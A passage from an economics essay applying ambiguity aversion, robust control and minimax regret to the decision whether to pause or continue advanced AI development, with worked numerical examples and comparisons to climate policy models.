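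Hansen and Miao also show that a coefficient suited to one problem may be wrong for another, even for the same planner. Suppose the move to advanced AI comes in ten steps, each with a tenth of the effect on expected utility under every expert's estimate. The switching point rises from 7.6 for the whole transition to about 76 for a single step. A planner with a coefficient of 10 would refuse the whole transition but accept each step if they judged it alone. In Hansen and Miao's model, ambiguity aversion disappears as the steps shrink, unless the planner raises the coefficient in proportion. This matters for AI because companies release their models one at a time.

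### What ambiguity aversion did to climate policy

Jones's growth model of AI and the one by Growiec and Prettner both use expected utility, so evidence on how far ambiguity aversion changes policy in a full economic model comes from climate economics.

Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, added smooth ambiguity to Nordhaus's DICE model. They took 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and weighted them equally. They calculated how much the world would gain by limiting carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level, as a percentage rise in a constant level of consumption.

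Ambiguity aversion made almost no difference with DICE's own damage formula, in which 5°C of warming costs 6.5 percent of output. With a steeper formula from Weitzman, in which 5°C costs 25 percent, it more than doubled the gain, from 20 percent to about 45 percent. (Those figures use a utility discount rate of 0.1 percent a year.) The 20 distributions differ most in their tails, which matter little if extreme warming does little harm. Every run used the same policy, so the results show how ambiguity aversion changes the value of cutting emissions, but not how much it would change the best policy.

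Millner and colleagues also proved that more ambiguity aversion makes deeper emissions cuts optimal if cutting helps most under the models with the worst outlook, and shallower cuts optimal if it helps most under the models with the best outlook. In both cases, the planner moves toward policies on which the models agree. Peixin Liu and colleagues found both effects in a 2025 model, according to AlphaGalileo's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions*.

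| What is ambiguous | Optimal cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.9% |
| Economic damage | 54.1% |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 48.8% |

In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger found that possible tipping points, the thresholds beyond which the climate system changes its behaviour, raise the optimal near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent. That figure excludes the effect of aversion to ambiguity about where the threshold lies, which in theory could raise or lower the tax. It raised the tax in their simulations, but a draft version, *Tipping points and ambiguity in IAMs*, reports that it mattered less for the cost of carbon than the possibility of tipping did. In *Pricing an Unknown Climate* (2022), Jensen and Traeger let the planner learn about climate sensitivity over time.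 They find that ambiguity aversion generally favours investing in a better future, but that the way climate uncertainty translates into welfare can change the size and even the sign of this effect.

So ambiguity aversion does not inherently favour the environment, or caution in general. It favours stopping AI in the invented problem because all three experts agree on what stopping is worth. Disagreement about the benefits of AI would strengthen the case for stopping. Suppose everyone agrees that δ is 12 percent, but the value of success could be anything from 1.05 to 1.4, roughly the range in Jones's results for γ = 2. Proceeding is then worth between 0.92 and 1.23, and a maxmin planner stops. In climate policy, ambiguity about the cost of precaution weakens the case for it. A planner who stops AI gives up its benefits, but never has to find out how large they were. The conclusion would change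 if stopping also had disputed dangers.

### How much one expert can matter

Under maxmin, one pessimist can overrule any number of other experts. Smooth ambiguity seems to avoid this, because the planner can give an outlier very little weight.

A penalty for ambiguity can still let one pessimistic expert determine the decision. Suppose 999 experts say 5 percent, one says 99 percent, and the planner weights them equally. The average δ is 5.1 percent, and a planner who follows expected utility proceeds. A planner with an exponential penalty and a coefficient of 7 stops, but would have proceeded with the original three experts, whose average was 12 percent. The pessimist has a weight of 0.001, but the penalty function multiplies it by about a thousand.

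The outcome is worse with the penalty function that Millner and colleagues use for positive utilities, φ(x) = x^(1−ξ)/(1−ξ). They regard values of ξ between 5 and 10 as plausible, based on another study's calibration to experiments. In the invented problem, the planner switches to stopping when ξ reaches about 7.7, which is within that range. The comparison is loose, because their main simulations measure utility down from its ceiling, while the invented problem measures it up from extinction. But if any expert is certain that proceeding leads to extinction, proceeding has an expected utility of zero under that expert's prior, and the penalty is infinite for any ξ above 1. The planner then stops no matter how little weight the expert has.

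This is Weitzman's dismal theorem in another form. Under expected utility, extreme views have limited influence because the loss from extinction is bounded, but a strong enough penalty for ambiguity removes that limit. A planner who uses smooth ambiguity should therefore check how the penalty applies to the most extreme expert's view, as well as how much weight that expert has. An exponential penalty with a coefficient of 2 passes this check easily, since the planner then values proceeding at about 1.18 on the advice of the thousand experts.

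### Paying to avoid information

A planner who follows expected utility never pays to avoid information, because they can always ignore it. Under maxmin, this is no longer true.

Suppose the three experts settle their dispute and agree, on excellent evidence, that δ is 12 percent. No ambiguity remains, and a maxmin planner values proceeding at 1.10. A laboratory then offers a new test of the AI. The result will be A or B with equal probability, but nobody knows which result would indicate a higher δ, or how much higher. For example, δ could be 24 percent after A and zero after B, the reverse, or 12 percent after either.

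A planner who sees A has to consider every δ from 0 to 24 percent. The worst of these makes proceeding worth 0.95, so the planner stops. The same reasoning makes the planner stop after B. Before the test, the planner wants to proceed but knows that either result will make them stop, so they would give up as much as 0.10 units of utility to prevent the test.

Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, because the planner makes a plan and then abandons it without learning anything that favours either option. A planner with smooth ambiguity preferences can behave the same way. If they give equal weight to the two extreme readings of the test, they switch to stopping at a coefficient of about 13.5.

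The best-known remedy comes from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who in 2003 described sets of priors, called rectangular, for which a maxmin planner always carries out their plans. To make the set rectangular here, the planner must allow from the start that A and B might both be bad signs, so that δ could be as high as 24 percent overall. The planner then stops before the test and has no plan to abandon. But this ignores the excellent evidence for 12 percent, and it works only if the planner knows in advance what information will arrive and in what order. The planner would still prefer not to have the test, because without it they could have kept to 12 percent and proceeded. For smooth ambiguity, Klibanoff and colleagues published a version in 2009 that builds consistency into the axioms, and Millner and colleagues used it in their climate simulations.

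The example depends on a test that nobody can interpret. If everyone knew that A meant 24 percent and B meant zero, the planner would stop after A and proceed after B. That plan is worth 1.125 on average, so the planner would want the test. The objection therefore applies to early safety tests whose meaning experts still dispute, and a planner who refused those might never get better ones. It gives no reason to expect ambiguity-averse planners to avoid research in general.

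### Whether a government should be averse to ambiguity

Even without these problems, ambiguity aversion might be a bias that governments should correct rather than a preference they should respect. Klibanoff and colleagues themselves say that ambiguity aversion is debatable as a standard of good reasoning, and claim only that many people would stand by ambiguity-averse choices after thinking them over.

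Followers of Savage would have the planner settle on some probabilities. That is easy with Ellsberg's urn, because there is no more reason to expect black than yellow, and the symmetry suggests equal odds. Gilboa and Marinacci consider the example misleading because few real problems are symmetric. They entered one patient's details into five online calculators for the risk of heart disease and got answers from 25 to 53 percent, even though doctors have enormous amounts of data on the disease. Savage's axioms require the patient to have a probability but don't determine which one. Gilboa and Marinacci ask whether it is rational to base a weighty decision on an arbitrary probability when one could admit to not knowing.

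A follower of Savage can reply that maxmin is arbitrary too. The planner who stops because of the third expert acts as if δ were 30 percent, and has no better reason to choose that number than 12 percent. Smooth ambiguity also needs weights on the experts, which the planner was assumed not to have, and Farber doubts that anyone can supply them when the range of possible models is unknown.

Millner and colleagues defend ambiguity aversion for planners in particular. Some probabilities come from comparing a model with data, while the weights on rival models are mostly a matter of judgment. Expected utility multiplies the two together and so treats them alike. Millner and colleagues think policymakers should care about the difference and prefer policies whose results depend less on arbitrary weights. They also point out that people often stick to Ellsberg's choices after learning which axiom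 they have broken, whereas people who violate expected utility in other well-known experiments often change their minds. This suggests that ambiguity aversion is more than a reasoning error, but it doesn't show that ambiguity aversion is a good basis for public policy.

As a compromise, *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) separates what a planner can prove from what a planner has to decide. It calls a choice objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if it does at least as well under maxmin. Neither option in the invented problem is objectively rational, so a government cannot claim that the evidence compels it to stop. Maxmin only offers a defensible way to decide when the evidence doesn't settle the question. The economist Truman Bewley suggested keeping the status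 quo unless some alternative is better under every prior. By that rule, a planner in a world without advanced AI stops, and a planner whose companies are already building it lets them continue. The three experts' estimates are the same in both cases, so the planners decide differently only because the status quo differs.

Farber's own defence of ambiguity aversion rests on disagreement between models. He accepts that the aversion may be irrational in a laboratory, where people know exactly what an urn might contain. Outside the laboratory, he argues, two models with completely different implications are a sign that nobody understands the situation, and the truth may differ from both. If he is right, a planner whose experts put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1 percent and 30 percent should worry more about what all the experts have left out than about which of them to believe. Maxmin,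 alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity cannot address that worry, because each treats the planner's set of priors as complete.

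## Robust control and the fear of a wrong model

Robust control is a method for making decisions with a model that is probably wrong in ways nobody can list. Engineers developed it to keep machines stable when the equations describing them are slightly off. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it to economic policy around 2001, and economists call the resulting decision rule multiplier preferences. This rule replaces the set of priors with one reference model, such as the 12 percent average in the invented problem, and a number that expresses how much the planner trusts it.

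### An opponent who pays to distort the model

The planner imagines an opponent, whom *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) calls a "malevolent player". The opponent picks the probabilities that make the planner's option look worst, but pays a penalty for departing from the reference model. The option f is worth

V(f) = min over q of { E_q[u(f)] + θ × R(q, p) },

where p is the reference model, q is the opponent's distorted version and θ is the price of distortion. R is relative entropy, which adds up over all states s:

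R(q, p) = Σ q(s) × log[q(s) / p(s)].

The penalty is almost zero for small distortions and rises steeply as they grow. If the reference model puts the probability of extinction at 12 percent, raising it to 15 percent gives a relative entropy of 0.004, raising it to 30 percent gives 0.115, and making extinction certain gives 2.12. A planner with a high θ trusts the reference model, and as θ goes to infinity the rule becomes expected utility maximization.

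The opponent moves probability between states until no further move helps. Putting a little more probability on state s changes expected utility in proportion to u(s), and changes the penalty in proportion to θ × (log[q(s)/p(s)] + 1). At the opponent's best choice these two effects have the same sum in every state, so log[q(s)/p(s)] equals −u(s)/θ plus a constant. Therefore

q(s) = p(s) × e^(−u(s)/θ) / E_p[e^(−u/θ)].

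This is exponential tilting. The opponent multiplies each state's probability by a factor that is larger for worse states, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Substituting q into the first formula gives V(f) = −θ × log E_p[e^(−u(f)/θ)]. This looks like the exponential version of smooth ambiguity, but it penalises variation in outcomes instead of variation between the experts' expected utilities.

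In the invented problem, proceeding is worth −θ × log(0.12 + 0.88 × e^(−1.25/θ)). Stopping is worth 1 at every θ because its utility is the same in both states, so the opponent can't lower its value by distorting the probabilities.

| θ | Distorted extinction probability | Value of proceeding | Highest reference probability at which the planner proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (expected utility) | 12% | 1.100 | 20% |
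| 5 | 14.9% | 1.082 | 18.1% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 1.052 | 15.3% |
| 1.09 | 30.0% | 1.000 | 12.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% | 0.825 | 5.8% |
| 0.25 | 95.3% | 0.518 | 1.2% |

The two options tie when θ is about 1.09, and the planner stops at any smaller θ. At the tie, the opponent has raised the extinction probability to 30 percent, which happens to be the third expert's estimate.

The planner still proceeds at θ = 2, even though the distorted probability is already above the 20 percent cutoff, because the opponent's penalty for distorting the probability is added to the value of proceeding. Under a variant of the rule called constraint preferences, the opponent can use a fixed budget of relative entropy without penalty. The planner then stops as soon as the budget exceeds 0.026, which is enough to raise the probability from 12 percent to 20 percent. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains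 that θ can be interpreted as the Lagrange multiplier on that budget, and that the two versions can produce the same observed behaviour although they rank plans differently.

### A catastrophe that arrives at random

If the danger lasts for years, the opponent distorts the hazard rate. Suppose the reference hazard is h, a catastrophe would cost the planner L units of utility, and the opponent multiplies the hazard by g. Per unit of time, this lowers the planner's expected utility by h × g × L and has a relative entropy of h × (1 − g + g log g). The opponent raises g until the extra damage, h × L, equals the extra penalty, θ × h × log g. So log g = L/θ, and

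distorted hazard = h × e^(L/θ).

*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for sudden events of any kind. With a loss of 1.25 and a θ of 1.09, the formula raises a hazard of 1 percent a year to 3.1 percent. The sign reverses for good events, so the opponent makes them rarer.

The distortion grows with the stakes, so it matters most to planners who have become rich. In Jones's simpler model, the planner decides how long to run the AI. Under expected utility, the planner weighs the gain from another year against an expected loss of h × L. Under multiplier preferences, that loss becomes h × θ × (e^(L/θ) − 1), which is always larger.

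With θ = 10, on Jones's scale where today's utility is 6, the planner with log utility runs the AI for 9 years instead of 40 and accepts an accumulated extinction risk of 9 percent instead of 33. With γ = 2, the planner runs it for 1.6 years instead of 4.5. This θ represents only moderate distrust, since the opponent raises the log planner's accumulated risk from 9 to 16 percent. In the invented problem, the same distrust relative to the stakes means a θ of about 1.8, and the planner still proceeds. The forty-year run under log utility is thus as sensitive to distrust of the hazard rate as it was to the rate itself.

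### How much pessimism the evidence allows

A critic could say that θ is just risk aversion under another name. In the invented problem, the planner makes exactly the same choices as someone who has no doubts about the 12 percent and maximises expected utility with the utility function −e^(−u/θ). QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture on computational economics, describes the same equivalence for a wide class of control problems. Even if excellent evidence showed that δ is 12 percent, a planner with θ = 1 would still stop. For the rule to reflect distrust of a model, θ has to depend on how good the evidence for the model is.

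The standard way to choose θ uses detection-error probabilities and goes back to a 2003 paper by Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent. The economist picks a trial value of θ and works out the distorted model. She then simulates data from both the reference model and the distorted one, making each series as long as the historical record, and uses a statistical test to guess which model produced each series. The detection-error probability is the average of the test's two error rates. If the test is often wrong, a sensible person could still worry about the distortion. If it is seldom wrong, economists could probably have ruled out the distorted model already from the historical record, so she raises θ. Economists commonly set the minimum detection-error probability at 10 or 20 percent.

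In monetary policy this works reasonably well, because a central bank has decades of quarterly data. But advanced AI is a one-off event. Suppose someone watched a single trial and had to say whether the extinction probability was 12 or 30 percent. The best rule is to guess 30 if extinction occurs and 12 if it doesn't. That guess is wrong 12 percent of the time when the truth is 12 and 70 percent of the time when the truth is 30, for an average of 41 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. It would take more than thirty independent trials to bring the error rate down to 10 percent.

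So the method barely limits the planner's pessimism. With one trial and a minimum error rate of 10 percent, the opponent can raise the extinction probability to at most 92 percent. With a minimum of 20 percent, the limit is 72 percent. The planner stops in either case. Even these figures overstate how much the method limits pessimism, because the planner has to choose before the trial, when the error rate is 50 percent for any pair of models, and because extinction would leave no one to record the outcome that favours the pessimistic model.

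Years of safe operation would help the planner estimate the hazard only slowly. A planner trying to tell a yearly hazard of 1 percent from one of 3.1 percent would still be wrong 41 percent of the time after ten years and 30 percent of the time after fifty. Smaller accidents happen more often and could supply more data, but using them to estimate extinction risk requires a model that connects the two, and the planner has reason to distrust that connection.

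Barnett and colleagues don't use detection errors. They hold that researchers should not decide how averse society is to uncertainty, so they solve their model for several values of θ and judge whether the distorted probabilities from each are reasonable. Hansen (2026), in *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, stresses that these probabilities show where an error in the model would do most harm, not what the planner believes. In the invented problem, a planner using this approach would ask whether 30 percent is too far-fetched to guard against. It probably isn't, since one of the three experts holds that view and a quarter of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey gave 25 percent or more. This makes stopping defensible, but the planner still has to decide whose estimates to take seriously.

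### Trusting a center that nobody agrees on

Multiplier preferences protect the planner against models near the reference but don't help in choosing the reference. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a history of research on monetary policy, recounts how the economists Andrew Levin and John Williams raised this objection in 2003. In their view, policymakers face rival models that may be far apart, so robustness around a single one "may be somewhat illusory". The invented problem supports their objection. At θ = 1, a planner who uses the experts' mean of 12 percent as the reference values proceeding at 0.99 and stops. A planner who uses their median of 5 percent values proceeding at 1.13 and proceeds. The policy therefore depends on how the experts' estimates are pooled, as it can under expected utility.

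The opponent also can't create an event that the reference model rules out. If p(s) is zero, exponential tilting leaves it at zero, and any distribution that gives s a positive probability has infinite relative entropy. A bettor whose reference model for Ellsberg's urn has no green balls will not be protected against green balls, however small θ is. This is a problem for a method meant to deal with wrong models, and more so for AI, since *Dark Speculation* argues that risk analysis in fields such as medicine works because people can at least name the bad events in advance. The invented problem partly avoids this, because its extinction state covers every way humanity could die out, including those nobody has thought of. But it has no state for an outcome worse than extinction, so the opponent cannot give such an outcome any probability.

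More recently, theorists have tried to combine doubt about which model is right with doubt about all of them. This work grew out of a problem with the axioms that had been supplied to justify multiplier preferences. Hansen and Sargent later showed that, in a setting with several statistical models, these axioms express doubt about the weights on the models. The original motivation for multiplier preferences was the fear of errors inside each model, which needed a different treatment.

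One answer, by Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, is the rule that Mudekereza's planner follows, which penalizes the opponent for moving away from the nearest trusted model. With the three experts, this rule is harsher than maxmin because the opponent starts from the third expert's 30 percent and raises it. At θ = 2, proceeding is worth 0.79, compared with 0.875 under maxmin.

Hansen's lecture also presents a version with two penalties, one for changing the weights on the models and one for distorting the models themselves. In the invented problem, each expert's estimate is a model with a weight of one third. The penalty is set at 0.2 for changing the weights and at 2 for distorting the models.

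| What the planner doubts | Value of proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.100 | Proceed |
| The weights on the experts | 1.031 | Proceed |
| Each expert's model | 1.062 | Proceed |
| Both | 0.961 | Stop |

Neither doubt alone would stop the planner, but the two together do. Their combined loss is 0.139, while the separate losses add up to 0.107, because a planner who already fears that the third expert is right has more to lose if that expert's model is also too optimistic. When the penalties on relative entropy are the same for both doubts, the result is the same as for a single reference of 12 percent, because relative entropy splits into a part for the weights and a part for the models, a property that Hansen and Miao use. The first table in this section therefore already includes both kinds of doubt, with the same penalty on each.

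### Green technology under a distrusted model

The climate model by Barnett and colleagues is the fullest application of robust control to dangerous economic growth. Its planner has log utility and a discount rate of 1 percent a year. The planner chooses how much carbon to emit, how much to invest in ordinary capital, and how much to spend on research into a technology that would make production carbon-free.

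Two events occur at random times. One is news that reveals which of twenty equally likely damage curves is the true one, and it arrives after warming passes 1.5°C and by 2.5°C at the latest. The other is the discovery of the green technology, which happens at a hazard rate proportional to the stock of knowledge from past research. The planner has doubts about four things: the productivity of capital, the climate's response to carbon (for which the model gives equal weight to 144 combinations of published climate models), the damage from warming, and the chance that research succeeds.

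The results below are for the start of the simulation. "Less" distrust means a θ of 0.1, and "more" means 0.05. These values are in the model's own units and can't be compared with those in the invented problem.

| | Full trust | Less distrust | More distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, share of output | 0.63% | 1.44% | 3.34% |
| Research spending if the planner doubts only the technology | 0.63% | 1.23% | 2.23% |
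| Carbon emissions, billion tonnes a year | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
| Distorted probability that the discovery comes before the damage news | 60% | 47% | 22% |

With more distrust, the planner spends five times as much on research but cuts emissions by only 9 percent. Doubt about the technology accounts for most of the change. Doubt about the climate's response has little effect, since the opponent raises the average response by only 5 percent. *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2021), an earlier paper, modeled uncertainty only about the physical and economic effects of carbon, and so left out doubt about the technology.

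Surprisingly, a planner who fears that research will fail can spend more on it. In a simplified version without the damage news, the distorted median wait for a discovery rises from 33 years under full trust to 66 with more distrust, which makes research less attractive. But distrust also makes a discovery more valuable, because a discovery would end the planner's exposure to climate damage. This second effect is larger over a wide range, so as θ falls, research spending in the simplified version rises from 0.75 percent of output to a high of nearly 2.9 percent. By a θ of 0.007 it has dropped back to 1.55 percent, because the planner has become so pessimistic about success that research looks less worthwhile.

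The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Barnett and colleagues present them as illustrations. Apart from the averaging over climate models, their two levels of distrust are equivalent to risk aversion coefficients of 11 and 21, far above the values of 1 to 3 in Jones's work. They also assume that, before the discovery, giving up fossil fuels would cost half of all output, compared with about 7.4 percent in DICE. They report that assumptions closer to other climate models lead to substantially less research. The small cut in emissions is also partly due to the model's set-up, in which a 10 percent rise in the price of dirty energy would, under full trust, reduce its use by only about half a percent.

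Guarding against a wrong model can call for stronger or weaker action, depending on how the economist formalizes the doubt. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* recounts that in monetary policy, doubt about how strongly the economy responds to interest rates can make a central bank act less, while robust control often makes it act more.

### From climate to AI

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a robust-control model of AI extinction. Mudekereza's paper on combining people's beliefs comes closest, but its worked applications are medical treatment, asset pricing and macroeconomic announcements. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the loss of control over AI as a hazard and notes that nobody has measured how far safety research reduces that hazard.

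The climate result about research appears to carry over to AI safety. Suppose a breakthrough in safety would remove the extinction risk entirely, so the planner could proceed with a certain utility of 1.25. Under expected utility, a 1 percent chance of such a breakthrough is worth 0.0015 units of utility, a hundredth of the gap between 1.25 and 1.10. By the formula for good events, it is worth 0.0019 at θ = 2 and 0.0022 at θ = 1.09, then falls to 0.0020 at θ = 0.5 and 0.0016 at θ = 0.25. The rise and fall have the same causes as in the climate model. Distrust of the model makes proceeding without the breakthrough look worse, which raises the gain from a breakthrough. Once the planner would rather stop than proceed without one, that gain stops growing, but the opponent keeps lowering the probability of a breakthrough.

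The result does not carry over to research that makes AI more capable. In the climate model, a discovery in green technology can only help, and a planner who distrusts the model spends more to find one sooner. A breakthrough in AI capabilities, however, may bring either wealth or extinction. Starting from a world without advanced AI, a planner with a θ of 1.09 treats extinction as 2.5 times as likely as the reference model implies, and success as only 0.8 times as likely. Distrust of the model therefore counts against racing toward advanced AI.

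The climate planner also has a better reference model. Physics and long temperature records constrain the 144 climate models, which is partly why distrust of them changes so little. Uncertainty about whether an unproven technology will succeed dominates the results, and that is the question with the least evidence. Nearly all the uncertainty about AI extinction concerns questions with similarly little evidence.

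## Minimax regret and the decision to pause or continue

Robust control starts from a reference model, and the experts in the invented problem cannot agree on one. Minimax regret requires neither a reference model nor weights on the experts. The planner lists the possible states and, for each one, calculates how far each option falls short of the best option in that state. The planner then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

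### Regret and the worst outcome

In symbols, the regret of option c in state s is

regret(c, s) = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s),

where w is utility and d runs over all the available options. Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald and three years before he published his postulates for expected utility. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) lists later uses in monopoly regulation and in deciding which innovations to approve.

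Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, treats "regret" as shorthand for how far a decision falls short of the best one available, so it doesn't matter that nobody would be left to feel regret after extinction.

Wald recommended judging each option by its worst outcome, as maxmin does. But one very bad state can then determine the decision, even if the choice hardly matters in that state. Suppose a planner knows that AI is safe but fears a nuclear war. If war comes, utility is 0.10 without AI and 0.09 with it. If there is peace, it is 1 without AI and 1.25 with it. Under maxmin, the planner gives up AI to gain 0.01 in the event of war. The largest regret is 0.01 from proceeding and 0.25 from stopping, so under minimax regret the planner proceeds. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main reason why planners of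 energy systems and flood defences like minimax regret.

They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the maximum regret led to 0.329. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised the average cost would have achieved 0.325. In these small problems, at least, minimax regret does only slightly worse than a rule that uses the probabilities.

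Savage also objected that the worst-case rule can make evidence useless, and Manski proved a version of this for medical trials. However a doctor uses the trial data, the data may wrongly favour a new treatment that is slightly worse than the old one. The worst-case rule avoids that small loss by never adopting the new treatment, however well the trial goes. Minimax regret also counts the loss from rejecting a treatment that works, and in common trial designs it comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better.

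### Probabilities or outcomes as states

To apply the rule to AI, the planner has to decide what counts as a state. One possibility is to treat each expert's estimate of δ as a state and use expected utility within it.

| | δ is 1% | δ is 5% | δ is 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Stop | 0.2375 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.2375 |

Under minimax regret the planner proceeds, as under expected utility. Under maxmin the planner stops, given the same three estimates, because that rule does not account for what the planner would lose by stopping if δ were low.

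The planner could instead treat the outcomes themselves as the states.

| | AI goes well | AI kills everyone | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Now the planner stops. The payoffs and the experts are the same in both tables.

A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. Because stopping has the same utility in every state, minimax regret proceeds whenever the midpoint between the lowest and highest δ is below the 20 percent cutoff. The experts' range of 1 to 30 percent has its midpoint at 15.5. Treating the outcomes as states amounts to allowing every δ from 0 to 100 percent, with a midpoint of 50. (Alpha-maxmin with equal weights on the best and worst cases gives the same decisions here.)

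Only the two ends of the range affect the result. The expert who says 5 percent has no influence, and neither would a thousand more experts with answers between 1 and 30 percent. Anderson and Zachary find the same pattern in larger problems. When a planner has to set n quantities, such as the capacities of n power stations, no more than n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. They warn that planners who adopt the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

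The main argument against using outcomes as states is that doing so discards all evidence about δ. The planner would stop even if every expert agreed that the chance of extinction was one in a billion, and would continue only if success were worth more than 2. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss this kind of mistake in general terms, calling someone who disregards credible information a "nihilist". They call the opposite error, ruling out possibilities without good grounds, "incredible certitude". They note that econometricians usually take the states to be the probability distributions that might describe the system under study.

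The convention of using probabilities as states suits medicine better than extinction, because a drug's success rate is a fact about many patients, while the transition to advanced AI happens only once. Someone might reasonably hold that the AI either will or won't kill everyone, so that "30 percent" describes an expert's ignorance rather than the world. Oddly, the convention also implies that if δ really is 1 percent, the regret of having proceeded is zero even if everyone dies.

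If the planner has some evidence about δ, it is still more defensible to treat probabilities as the states, because a policy that no evidence could change is hard to justify. But the decision to proceed is only as defensible as the range from 1 to 30 percent. If the highest credible estimate were above 39 percent, the planner would stop. Adding Yampolskiy's 99 percent raises the midpoint to 50 percent, the same as when the outcomes are the states. With the middle half of the AI researchers' answers, from 1 to 25 percent, the midpoint is 13 percent and the planner proceeds. The dispute about how to describe the states is therefore largely about whom to count as an expert.

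### How an option nobody chooses can change the decision

Suppose an agency proposes a large, expensive programme to defend society against dangerous AI. If δ is 1 percent, the programme is mostly waste and is worth 0.5. If δ is 5 percent, it is worth 0.6. If δ is 30 percent, it prevents most of the harm and is worth 1.2.

| | δ is 1% | δ is 5% | δ is 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
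| Stop | 0.2375 | 0.1875 | 0.2 | 0.2375 |
| Defensive programme | 0.7375 | 0.5875 | 0 | 0.7375 |

The planner rejects the programme because it has by far the largest regret, but adding it to the options changes the choice from proceeding to stopping. If δ is 30 percent, the value of the best available option rises from 1 to 1.2, which adds 0.2 to the regret of both proceeding and stopping. That was already the worst state for proceeding, whereas stopping previously had no regret in it. Proceeding still beats each of the other options when the planner compares them two at a time, and loses only when all three are available.

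Expected utility and maxmin can't have this flaw, because under both rules an option's value doesn't depend on which other options are available. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called the flaw "very serious", since an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the rest. Economists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Minimax regret satisfies a weaker principle, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses as an axiom. If there is no state in which a new option is strictly better than every existing one, adding it changes the choice only if the new option is itself chosen. The defensive programme can change the decision only because it is the best option when δ is 30 percent.

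Manski thinks the objection is overrated. He cares about whether breaking the principle leads to bad decisions, and he notes that when minimax regret picks a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The economist Amartya Sen had also argued against judging a decision rule by such axioms without considering the context. The programme also isn't irrelevant, because its existence means that a planner who stops when δ is 30 percent has missed a chance to do better.

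This defence is fair when the list of options is given, but in AI policy, people with an interest in the result help to write the list. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could exploit the rule when a planner chooses between their projects. In the invented problem, once the agency's proposal has switched the planner from proceeding to stopping, an AI company could propose a crash effort worth 1.5 if δ is 1 percent, 1.35 if it is 5 percent and 0.3 if it is 30 percent. The planner rejects this proposal too, because its largest regret is 0.9. But adding it to the list raises the largest regret from stopping to 0.5 and leaves that from proceeding at 0.325, so the planner switches back to proceeding without adopting either proposal.

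### Proceeding by a chance or a share

So far the planner has had to choose one option outright. If the planner can mix them, minimax regret always does. Let x be the share given to proceeding, with probabilities as states. If δ is 1 percent, the regret is (1 − x) × 0.2375, because the planner has proceeded too little. If δ is 30 percent, the regret is x × 0.125. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

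x = 0.2375 / (0.2375 + 0.125) = 0.66.

The largest regret is then 0.08, compared with 0.125 for proceeding outright. With outcomes as states, the same formula gives x = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20 and a largest regret of 0.20. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, reports a proof that if the planner doesn't know which of two options is better, the share lies strictly between 0 and 1.

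Splitting the allocation makes sense for a health service. It can give one drug to two thirds of its patients and another to the rest, which limits the damage whichever drug is worse. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Extinction, however, would kill everyone at once, and it's not obvious what a share of 0.66 would mean in the decision to pause or continue.

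The minimax-regret policy could be a lottery with a 66 percent chance of proceeding. The lottery lowers regret only when the planner averages over the possible outcomes before the draw. After the draw, the planner faces the full regret of one option and, by the same rule, would prefer to draw again. Few citizens would accept a lottery for a decision about their survival.

A mixed answer could also mean that only some countries proceed. The result then depends on whether an AI built in one country endangers the others. Suppose it endangers everyone equally, and the benefits are proportional to the share of the world that proceeds. If two thirds of the world proceeds, the largest regret is 0.18, which is worse than the 0.125 if everyone does. If 1 percent proceeds, it is 0.30, because humanity bears the whole risk for almost none of the gain. Under these assumptions, the planner should have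 either every country proceed or none.

The idea works best if the share refers to the scale of AI, such as how many systems run or how much people let them decide. If halving the scale halves both the benefits and δ, the planner should run AI at about 70 percent of full scale, which limits the largest regret to 0.07. Such proportional scaling may be realistic for dangers that accumulate with use. It is less realistic if the danger comes from building one sufficiently capable system, since the smallest scale at which anyone can build it may already carry most of the risk.

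### Regret in climate policy

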